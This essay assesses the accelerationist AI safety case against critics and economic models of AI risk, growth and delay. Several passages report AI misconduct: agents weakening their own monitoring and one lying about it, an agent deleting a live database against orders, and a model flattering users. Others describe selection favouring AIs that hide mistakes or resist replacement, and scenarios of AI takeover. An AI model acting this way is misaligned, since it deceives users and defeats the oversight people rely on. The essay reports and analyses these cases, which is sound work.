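Accelerationists have their own safety plan, which is to have so many people build and own AI that no single system or owner can dominate the rest. The plan doesn't require anyone to choose the order of inventions. Critics who accuse accelerationists of ignoring safety usually overlook this plan, although it is probably the best part of the movement's thinking.

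The argument for open competition starts from the claim that people won't keep paying for an AI that cheats or injures them, so developers have a reason to build AIs that do what people want. Verdon told Hsu that capitalism gives people a ledger of value and a way to exchange it, which turns greed into "sort of emergent altruism". He also compares a free market to many walkers spread out over a landscape of ideas. Some find routes that no planner would have tried, and a regulator who keeps the walkers together prevents those discoveries.

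The plan also relies on a balance of power. If thousands of people own capable AIs, one that turns on the public will face opposition from the others. George Hotz, a programmer who debated Leahy in 2023, thinks this is the only kind of safety available because he believes nobody can truly align an AI. Verdon supports open source for the sake of this balance, though he admits open source isn't perfect, and he discussed a "Second Amendment" for AI with the same purpose in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

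He most fears a gap in capability that would let the leading company or country predict what the others would do and so control them. He thinks fear of AI makes such a gap more likely, because it gives governments an excuse to merge with the leading laboratories until each country has its own singleton. He accuses Anthropic of being obsessed with building a singleton, and says the market doesn't want one.

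The worry has some basis. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that the first group to align a powerful AI would need to use it for a "pivotal act" drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. His stand-in example was an AI that destroys the world's AI chips. Anyone who could do that would have great power over everyone else, however good their intentions.

### Lead in the petrol

Leahy opened Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) by asking Verdon whether governments should ever ban a technology. Verdon eventually agreed that they might. They then discussed leaded petrol, a difficult example for anyone who expects customers to keep a product safe.

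American drivers could buy leaded gasoline from 1923. The lead stopped their engines from knocking, but its fumes harmed people who had no part in the sale. Suppose the additive saves a driver 2 cents a gallon and does 20 cents' worth of damage to the health of people nearby. Every driver buys it, everybody is worse off on balance, and a refiner who leaves the lead out loses customers to one who doesn't. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality, and more competition makes it worse.

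The industry had early warning that leaded petrol was dangerous. In October 1924 the lead additive killed five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey and drove others violently insane. *Ethyl lead gas history* describes how public health experts pressed for a permanent national ban, and how completely people later forgot the dispute. The descendants of one poisoned worker learned about the accident only in 2005. In 1986 the president of the industry's trade association was still calling 10 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood "absolutely safe", as quoted in Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Quotes*. The American government's threshold for concern in young children is now 3.5 micrograms. As regulators phased out leaded petrol, the average level in those children fell by about three-quarters between the late 1970s and 1990.

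An accelerationist can reply that the government failed too. In 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and lead stayed in gasoline for another half-century. That is true, and it's a reason to distrust any regulator who relies on the industry for evidence. But governments, not drivers' buying choices, finally removed the lead in one country after another.

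On a 2023 call transcribed by diyhpl.us, Verdon complained about people who see that somebody has been hurt and want to destroy the whole "techno-capital machine". But most critics of leaded petrol wanted only to have refiners remove the lead, and the car industry survived the change.

AI can also hurt people who never bought it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor. Still, the patients hadn't chosen OpenAI, so they couldn't punish it by switching to a competitor.

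The usual market-friendly remedy is to make companies pay for the damage they cause. An accelerationist could accept this, since it gives nobody control over research, and it works well for moderate harms. It fails for very large ones because a company can't pay more than it owns, and no court could award damages after a catastrophe that nobody survived.

Customers don't always choose well for themselves either. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said it had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. The market's defenders can call the withdrawal a quick correction. But when OpenAI retired GPT-4o that August, so many users missed its warmth that the company brought it back for paying customers.

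### Breeding the wrong machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition might favour dangerous AIs even if prices reflected every harm. He starts from conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. A population evolves by natural selection if its members differ, if new members resemble the ones they came from, and if some kinds leave more successors than others. Hendrycks argues that AIs meet all three conditions, because developers build many kinds, base new models on the old ones that worked, and drop the ones that don't sell.

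An AI that makes itself hard to replace will tend to last, and so will one that hides its mistakes from whoever decides whether to keep using it. Firms will also compete by taking people out of decisions. If one company takes a day over a job because a manager approves every step, and its rival's AI finishes the same job in a minute, the company will soon remove the manager. Hendrycks expects this pressure to produce AIs that are selfish in the biologist's sense, meaning they act in ways that help them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they have any feelings about it.

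Verdon replies that people who fear AI imagine machines as greedy humans. He describes current AIs as "stateless machines" that start up with a set of notes, like the man without a memory in the film *Memento*, do a bit of work and shut down. He says they have little interest in their own survival. He allows that they may want to persist if this changes, and says threats to bomb their data centres would then provoke the war that people want to avoid.

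But his own theory, that every system tries to maximise its persistence, predicts the change. If he is right, a free market in AIs should produce machines that try to preserve themselves, so Hendrycks's conclusion follows at least as easily from e/acc's premises as from Hendrycks's own.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich gave a better reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They point out that natural selection produces selfishness when nobody is in charge of breeding. Farmers and dog owners have bred animals for docility for thousands of years, and AI developers choose among machines in much the same way. This seems right as long as people do the choosing and can see what they are choosing. But AIs, unlike dogs, now write much of the software that goes into their successors. The GPT-4o episode also suggests that developers who mean to select for helpfulness can end up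 selecting for the appearance of it.

Recent incidents mostly fit neither picture. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted an entrepreneur's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) described two agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

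Verdon could fairly say that none of this proves the agents wanted to survive or gain power. But it does undermine the comfort he takes from their lack of self-interest, because an agent that is only trying to finish its job can still switch off the system that monitors it.

### Can rival AIs check each other?

Suppose five AIs from different companies each inspect the work of a sixth, and each misses one dangerous act in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss only one dangerous act in 100,000. If they share a blind spot, all five may miss the same one in ten, in which case the other four inspectors add no protection beyond the first.

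The evidence so far suggests that AI models share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Competing companies use much the same training text and methods, so having many AIs gives less variety than accelerationists hope for.

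Speed is another problem for the balance of power. Buterin told 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on the world's most pressing problems, that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between the leader and its followers stays the same. If the growth itself speeds up, the leader pulls away. That could happen once AIs do much of the work of improving AI. As an illustration, let an AI's capability $x$ grow at the rate

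$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x^2}{2}$$

per year, and let the leader start 20 per cent ahead:

| Years | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 1.6 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

The follower keeps improving faster and faster but ends up with a sixth of the leader's capability. Real growth would run into shortages of chips and electricity long before the explosion the equation predicts. But in Buterin's worst case, which doesn't depend on this equation, somebody makes one sudden leap, uses it to find all the other improvements first, and takes over.

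This seems to me the most serious internal difficulty in the accelerationist safety case.

Verdon wants AI to improve as fast as possible and also wants the gap between the leaders and everybody else to stay small. The faster AI improves itself, the harder it is to have both.

His best reply is that followers can copy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have stayed about six months behind the best closed ones for several years. That is good evidence that no developer has gained an insurmountable lead yet. But a six-month lag matters more when progress is faster. A follower six months behind has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every six months, but only an eighth if it doubles every two.

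The frontier also has fewer competitors than the plan requires. In 2026 the hosts of All-In, Sacks's podcast, discussed it as a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, both with good reason to favour rules that keep others out. That leaves out Google, whose Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on an independent ranking in late October, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three companies that keep overtaking each other are competing, but three is far fewer than thousands. The cost of chips and data centres was enough to narrow the field while America had no federal licensing of AI. Verdon says the market doesn't want a singleton, but customers want the best model they can get, and their money pays for the leader's next one.

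### A fighter jet for everyone

In the same debate, Leahy asked whether anyone should publish the blueprints of the F-16 fighter jet, and then whether anyone should publish an AI that could design one. The jet is a poor example because a terrorist with perfect blueprints would still need a factory, an engine and a pilot. The question is harder when information is most of what an attacker lacks, as with a program that breaks into computers, and perhaps with instructions for making a dangerous virus.

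If any laboratory can release a model openly, the outcome depends on the judgement of whoever is least careful. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), and it can arise even when every laboratory means well. Suppose that publishing a certain model would do one unit of harm, and that each laboratory estimates the effect with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of one unit. A single laboratory would wrongly think publication beneficial 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one laboratory publishes is 58 per cent if five are free to do so, and 82 per cent if ten are.

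The same arithmetic also supports a complaint that accelerationists make about regulation. If publication would do good of size 1 and any of ten bodies can veto it, the chance that at least one wrongly vetoes it is again 82 per cent. A majority vote among five would be wrong only about 3 per cent of the time in either case, if their errors were independent. The curse is therefore an argument for deciding together rather than for a single controller, who would be wrong 16 per cent of the time and might also have bad motives.

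An Astral Codex Ten essay expresses little worry about an open-weight AI taking over by itself, since the closed models would have six months to warn people and prepare defences. It treats human misuse as more troubling, because AIs can already hack effectively. Six months is also short for some kinds of defence. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but Americans outside the trials couldn't get it until December.

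Closed models can be misused, but their developers can catch the misuse and stop it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. The company noticed and banned the accounts. A developer can't do this when the model runs on the attacker's own computer, and the safeguards built into a downloaded model can be removed. In 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than 200 dollars.

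Defenders can download the same models as attackers. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that more investment on both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. A program has a limited number of flaws, so a defender with good enough tools may find and fix them all before anyone can use them. This is the best argument for wide access to hacking AIs, though it assumes that people install the fixes. It works less well for disease, because nobody can quickly immunize eight billion people.

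In a footnote, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* suggests a different kind of decentralisation: an archipelago of "network states", the investor Balaji Srinivasan's idea of online communities that acquire land and govern themselves. These states would compete for members and money until several good forms of government emerged. This might be an excellent way to find out which tax system or school works best, but it depends on each state's mistakes harming only that state, and a virus that escapes from one state's laboratory will reach the others.

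In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a longtime AI commentator, compares a world with one dominant AI to a world with many. Both worlds are dangerous, as the title suggests. Verdon describes the danger of one dominant AI well but says much less about the danger of many.

### Cutting off the bad extremes

Accelerationists argue that, in general, trying to prevent the worst outcomes also means losing the best ones. Verdon told Hsu that people who fear AI want to reduce the variance of the future so that they can feel in control, and that this also stops exploration.

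Whether restrictions block marvels as often as disasters depends on how well anyone can tell them apart in advance. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 projects will be marvels and 10 will be disasters. A government that blocks half of the projects at random will, on average, prevent five disasters and lose five marvels. If it instead blocks only the projects flagged by a safety test, and the test flags 80 per cent of the disasters and 10 per cent of everything else, it will prevent eight disasters and lose one marvel, along with 98 ordinary projects.

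The history of drug regulation supports both sides. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of safety, and the United States largely escaped the birth defects it caused elsewhere. Congress tightened the rules in 1962. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, with little evidence that the missing drugs would have been useless. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall the law caused.

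The accelerationist claim therefore holds for crude tests but not as a general rule. It would be much stronger as the narrower complaint that nobody yet has a good test for dangerous AI. That complaint has some force, but it also weakens the case for releasing the models, because the amount of harm a disaster could do matters even more if people can't tell beforehand which models will be very beneficial and which disastrous.

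### Growth and ruin

Leahy's main argument, which he reached only late in the debate, was that if people keep taking risks that could end in extinction, with no plan to stop or to rule out the worst outcomes, then sooner or later extinction will happen. Verdon agreed that institutions and policy would need work but thought it was far too early to start. When Leahy asked how anybody would know the right time, Verdon said only that it wasn't now.

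A simple comparison shows what is at stake. One civilisation grows by 10 per cent a year and runs a 1 per cent risk of ruin each year. Another grows by 3 per cent and runs a risk of 0.1 per cent. After a century:

| | Fast | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Chance of survival** | 37% | 90% |
| **Output if it survives, as a multiple of the start** | about 13,800 | about 19 |
| **Expected output, counting ruin as zero** | about 5,000 | about 17 |

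Anyone who wants the highest expected output should choose the fast civilisation, because its expected output is nearly 300 times higher, even though it will probably be dead. After 1,000 years its chance of survival is about one in 23,000, but its lead in expected output is even larger because it is so rich in the few cases where it survives.

Most people would find that a strange way to choose, because they tend to care less about each extra dollar as they get richer. If every tenfold increase in output adds the same amount of value, the slow civilisation does better over the century as long as keeping today's world matters more than making it about four and a half times richer. Anyone who wants civilisation to last should also choose the slow one, which has an expected lifespan of about 1,000 years instead of 100.

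Verdon told Hsu that he is trying to maximise civilisation's "coherence time", meaning how long it holds together. On these numbers, that goal favours the slow path by ten to one, while maximising total energy or total intelligence favours the fast one, so he can't keep treating them as a single goal.

An accelerationist can dispute the numbers, which are invented. If the fast civilisation's risk were also 0.1 per cent, it would do at least as well on every measure, and faster growth might reduce the risk by funding better medicine or a defence against asteroids. This is a serious reply, but it makes the case for speed depend on an estimate of the danger, which is what Leahy was asking for. Fisher's theorem can't provide that estimate because it assumes that the population survives.

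### Buterin's alternative

Buterin fears concentrated power as much as Verdon does, so he is hard to dismiss as a "doomer". In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he agreed that technology has been enormously good for people and that delaying it does great harm. But he objected to treating all technology alike, because some inventions make it easier to attack and others make it easier to defend. He thinks freedom does better where defence is easy, as in Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people govern themselves without a powerful ruler to protect them.

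The "d" in d/acc can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin wants faster work on air filters, on lamps whose ultraviolet light kills germs without hurting people, and on early detection of new diseases. For computers he favours encryption and mathematical proofs that software does what it should. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) added longevity, decentralised AI and "physical resilience" to the list at a one-day summit of supporters.

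Like unleaded petrol, these technologies benefit people who don't pay for them. If a restaurant cleans its air, a diner who avoids catching flu there also doesn't pass it on to people who have never eaten there. The restaurant can't charge those people, so it does less to clean its air than everybody would like. Markets left alone will therefore tend to produce too little defence, and Buterin wants donors and governments to make up the shortfall. In notes published two days after Buterin's essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) said it tried to use market forces "without lionizing them".

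Buterin also has unusual experience with the kind of balance that accelerationists want among many AIs. He and his colleagues at Ethereum worked for years, with mixed success, to stop any one company or piece of software from dominating their network. He concluded that such a balance is probably unstable and that people have to keep working to maintain it.

Accelerationists have two good objections to d/acc. The first is that somebody has to decide which technologies count as defensive, and the *Notes* give reasons to doubt that any central body can. The second is that many technologies can be used for both attack and defence. An AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and researchers who study a virus to make a vaccine also learn how it spreads. Buterin can answer that some technologies are still clearly defensive, such as air filters, which would be hard to use as weapons.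 He also relies mostly on grants and on engineers' own choices of work, so a mistaken judgement would waste money but wouldn't ban any technology.

The larger gap in d/acc is that defensive technology may not hold against an AI much cleverer than the people who built the defences. In *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, Buterin proposed two further measures. The first would make the users, owners and developers of an AI legally liable for the harm it does. The second, if liability seemed too weak, would let governments cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received new digital signatures from three international bodies every week.

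That July, he moved partly back towards Verdon's position when he criticised *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which a superhuman AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons. He thought the scenario gave the attacker astonishing new powers but left everyone else's defences almost where they are today. He saw this as a reason both to slow the leaders down and to spread their abilities more widely.

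Verdon and Buterin were still arguing about this in 2026, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Verdon could reasonably call Buterin's chip proposal a switch that turns off the world, and ask who would guard it. Buterin designed it with that worry in mind. A signature would work for every chip or for none, so the people who held the keys couldn't favour one company or country over another. Verdon told Hsu that he wants AI power to be symmetrical, and such a pause would leave it about as symmetrical as before.

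## Does the cost of delay justify maximum speed?

The pause that Buterin proposed would last only a year or two, but even that would do some harm. The harm from delay is the accelerationists' strongest argument, and it doesn't depend on their claims about thermodynamics. If AI is going to cure diseases and make people much richer, then with each year of delay, people die who would have lived and others stay poorer than they had to be.

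Andreessen makes the argument most harshly, writing in his manifesto that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and calling such preventable deaths "a form of murder". Barnett argues more mildly that speed could save billions of people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the world's deaths from disease, ageing and other tragedies at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Delay could also greatly reduce wealth. If AI raised growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, a country that started at once would be 6.7 times as rich after twenty years, while one that waited ten years would be only 3.2 times as rich.

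Not all of those 62 million deaths could be blamed on slowing AI. New medicines need trials and then years to reach most of the world, and a government could slow the largest general-purpose models while leaving drug-discovery software alone. If Andreessen's standard makes people who slow AI responsible for the deaths they fail to prevent, it also makes people who rush AI responsible for any catastrophe that more time would have prevented. Deciding whether to slow AI therefore requires comparing the two death tolls, which philosophers and economists have been trying to do for more than twenty years.

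### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) started from an observation Verdon could have made, that almost none of the stars' energy is being used. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about $10^{13}$ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every century of delay in settling them would lose about $10^{23}$ lives, or more than ten trillion per second. This seems to imply that a utilitarian should want technology to develop as fast as possible.

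Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because a delay would lose only part of the future that extinction would lose entirely. Suppose civilisation could flourish for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he wrote that cutting the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

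The main assumption behind this figure is that a life that never begins is as great a loss as a life cut short, however far in the future it would have been. People who don't accept that have no reason to accept the figure of ten million years. The figure also leaves out any danger in waiting. If war or engineered disease has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, and advanced AI would remove that danger, then ten years of waiting adds about one percentage point of risk, which cancels the percentage point that the delay was meant to remove. This doesn't affect Bostrom's advice to put survival first, but delay would no longer be almost harmless.

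Nor does the calculation discount the future. The exchange rate between risk and delay is extremely sensitive to all three choices:

| Whose lives count | Delay worth accepting to cut extinction risk by one point |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone who could ever live, if waiting is safe | over 10 million years |
| The same, if waiting carries a 0.1% yearly risk that AI would end | about 10 years |
| The same, if waiting is safe but value is discounted at 1% a year | about 1 year |
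| Only people alive now | about 16 months |

The last row compares 83 million deaths, or one per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people, with 62 million deaths a year. This rests on the generous assumption that a successful AI would have prevented all 62 million.

Bostrom considered this last view in 2003. He reasoned that if nobody alive today would live to see the stars settled, each of us would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which is terrible but comparable to the harm done by poverty and disease. If a cure for ageing might let some of us live that long, we have reason to want both safety and speed, and would have to balance the chance of dying of old age against the chance of dying in a catastrophe.

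This is a good argument for people like Barnett, who care about saving those now alive. It fits Verdon badly because he wants civilisation to last and spread through the galaxy, which puts him in the first two rows of the table, where speed is worth least.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate $g$ while carrying a constant yearly chance $\delta$ of killing everyone. The longer people run it, the richer they become if they survive. They should stop when

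$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of the AI brings extra consumption worth $g$ and an expected loss of life worth $\delta \times v(c)$, so it is worth running until the two are equal. Americans' behaviour suggests that they value a year of life at about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year each, so $v$ is now about 6.

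Take 10 per cent growth, a deliberately high figure that Jones chose to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and a 1 per cent yearly risk, which he says he made up. Then $g/\delta$ is 10, and people should run the AI until $v$ has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the sum is short enough to do by hand:

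1. With today's consumption set at 1, $v(c) = 6 + \ln c$.
2. For $v$ to reach 10, $\ln c$ must be 4, so $c = e^4$, or about 55.
3. At 10 per cent growth, that takes $4/0.10 = 40$ years.
4. The chance of surviving 40 years is $e^{-0.01 \times 40} = e^{-0.4}$, or about 67 per cent.

So people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to make the survivors 55 times richer. But if the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, $g/\delta$ is 5, which is below 6, so they should never switch the AI on.

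The answer is just as sensitive to how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with $\gamma$, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If $\gamma$ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before, and $v(c) = 7c - 1$. Then $v$ reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent, so people should run the AI for four and a half years and accept a 4 per cent risk.

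Jones then studied a version in which all the risk comes at once, when people first adopt the AI. He calculated the largest risk worth taking, compared with carrying on at 2 per cent growth:

| | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **γ = 1.01** | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| **γ = 2** | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| **γ = 3** | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

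Economists usually assume a $\gamma$ above 1, and Jones found the results for logarithmic utility unappealing. At these higher values, even infinite wealth justifies very little risk, because the benefit anyone can get from money is limited. Longer life, however, is the same kind of good as not being killed, so doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years makes a risk of more than one in four acceptable. Accelerationists therefore have much more reason to emphasize medicine than abundance.

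Jones also found a result that challenges people who cite the far future as a reason for caution. When he gave future generations much more weight and let AI halve the death rate, the acceptable risk rose above 90 per cent, because in his model a lower death rate benefits every later generation and increases their number. But his society must either take the gamble now or never have the AI, whereas Bostrom in 2003 assumed that a delayed future would still arrive. Jones's percentages can therefore show that a gamble is better than never having the AI, but not that it should be taken this year. He notes himself that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code, and the new results included some cases where a pause was best.

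### Better technology, slower adoption

Waiting also gives people time to find out how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model around this. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may or may not have a disaster in store. If the disaster comes, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage, and some of them can't switch back. In the simple case where the technology suits every sector equally, a sector should switch when

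$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(d-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

- $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the output of the new and old technologies, and $g_N$ and $g_O$ are their growth rates.
- $\mu$ is the current belief that a disaster is coming at all, and $\lambda$ is how quickly it would arrive if so.
- $\eta$ is the chance that the sector can't switch back.
- $d$ is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output from the new technology.
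- $\rho$ is the discount rate.

The left side is what the sector gains by switching now, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck with the technology when a disaster happens. As years pass without a disaster, $\mu$ falls and more sectors should switch.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. They also assume that half the sectors couldn't switch back to the old technology and that damages would range from one to five times output. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8 per cent. With the old technology growing at 2 per cent a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows at 2.6 per cent, but almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. By year 40, their formula has 78 per cent of sectors switching at the lower growth rate and only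 30 per cent at the higher one.

This is the reverse of what an accelerationist would expect, and it follows because the harm grows with the technology's abilities. At the paper's discount rate of 4 per cent, permanent damage that grows at 3.8 per cent a year has seven times the present value of the same damage growing at 2.6 per cent. A short delay reduces the value of such a rich future only slightly. Private firms would still adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage, and they might start with the most harmful uses.

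The result depends on damages exceeding the technology's whole output. When Acemoglu and Lensman assumed smaller damages, faster growth meant that sectors should switch sooner. The model also requires $g_N$ to stay below the discount rate, so it can't describe the 10 per cent growth that Jones considers.

The weakness that most helps accelerationists is the assumption that people learn about the danger simply as time passes. If they learn mainly by using the technology, a society that waits will learn little. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that this is a reason to try the technology early in a few places where mistakes are reversible. It gives little reason to adopt it everywhere at once, since an experiment is safer when it leaves out most of the economy.

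### Hurrying through the dangerous years

The best formal argument that speed can make people safer comes from Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the chance that civilisation survives for good as

$$S_\infty = \exp\left(-\int_0^\infty \delta_t\,dt\right)$$

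where $\delta_t$ is the risk of catastrophe at time $t$. The integral adds up the risk over all of time, so survival is possible only if the risk eventually falls towards zero. Suppose that the risk depends on which technologies exist, and that civilisation has to get through a stage that carries a 0.1 per cent risk every year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of surviving it is about 90 per cent. If people develop technology twice as fast and get through in 50 years, it is 95 per cent. Stopping in the middle would be the worst choice, because the yearly risk would then continue until it killed everyone.

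They call this "state risk". They argue that risk rises at first but later falls as people grow rich, because rich people lose little by giving up some consumption for safety and have more to lose in a catastrophe. They call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar hump that economists have proposed for pollution. In this model, civilisation has a chance of lasting only if $\gamma$ is above 1, the same range in which Jones found people unwilling to gamble for wealth.

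Assuming a current risk of catastrophe of 0.1 per cent a year, they put the chance of long-run survival at about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. The leap would do more harm than good if it carried more than about a 1.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

Transition risk is the danger that comes from developing something new, not from having it around. Speed may not reduce it. If inventing things twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, the total risk stays the same. If it quadruples the yearly risk, because people have less time to check each invention, the total doubles. AI brings both state risks and transition risks. Terrorists with access to an existing model are a state risk, which better defences might end. The first launch of a superintelligence that may not share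 its makers' goals is mostly a transition risk, and launching it sooner doesn't reduce that risk.

The pro-acceleration newsletter Faster, Please! uses the paper in *AI acceleration*, a post whose subtitle calls acceleration "the solution to AI risk". But Trammell and Aschenbrenner studied speeding up every technology at once, including defences, whereas e/acc mainly wants to speed up AI. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while only the dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival falls to zero. In most of their results, speed also helps partly because societies become rich sooner and so regulate strictly sooner. They add that their paper does not support Andreessen if he thinks regulation should never be strict.

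The stronger results also assume that governments make the best possible tradeoff between consumption and safety, and a movement that campaigns against safety rules makes this less likely. In a later version with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a strong argument against stopping technology as a whole. It also implies that growth could exceed the safest rate, so it doesn't support going as fast as possible.

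### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's 2026 paper comes closest to giving accelerationists what they want. He considers only people alive now. Forgoing superintelligence means near-certain death for all of them within a few decades, so he compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the more common comparison to Russian roulette. He takes 40 years as the average time people have left. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it then raises life expectancy if the chance $x$ that it kills everybody satisfies

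$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the AI added only 20 years of life instead, the limit would be 33 per cent.

As with Jones's first results, the choice here is between now and never. Bostrom goes on to let people wait while researchers make the AI safer. Suppose people die at a rate $m_0$ before the launch and $m_1$ after it, and the risk of catastrophe falls continuously at a rate $k$. In the simplest version, where every year of life counts equally, it follows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

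$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}$$

With $m_0 = 1/40$, $m_1 = 1/1400$ and a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best waiting times are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of its level | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours one because waiting soon achieves enough. Bostrom found the same pattern. He also found that people should wait longer if they discount the future or are averse to gambling with their lives, and less time if life after the launch would be much better.

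One of his simplifications overstates the harm of waiting. He assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 per cent a year. The current rate is lower because most people now alive are young and will die later. At today's rate, with safety improving by 10 per cent a year, the risk at which people should launch falls from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. That threshold would rise again as the population aged, so the correction matters most for delays of a few years, the only delays anybody is seriously proposing.

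In a more realistic version, Bostrom divides the work into stages. Before the system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones, and safety improves at a moderate pace. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use its abilities in their work, so he expects safety to improve very fast for weeks or months, then fairly fast for perhaps a year before progress slows. In many cases the best plan is to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months to a few years before releasing it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, he would replace the fixed date with a rule to launch soon if it keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing.

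So even the paper most favourable to speed usually includes a pause, and it comes when a company racing its rivals would least want one. Speed before that point helps only if somebody can stop afterwards. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit the idea of pausing, push the work into military laboratories, or let chips and methods accumulate until progress resumed dangerously fast. He says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy.

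Bostrom's comparison with surgery is also limited because a patient consents to the risk for himself, while whoever launches a superintelligence takes it on behalf of everyone. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose by hurrying, and he thinks giving them extra weight would favour an earlier launch. Children would generally do better to wait. His calculation excludes future generations, which he leaves for later work.

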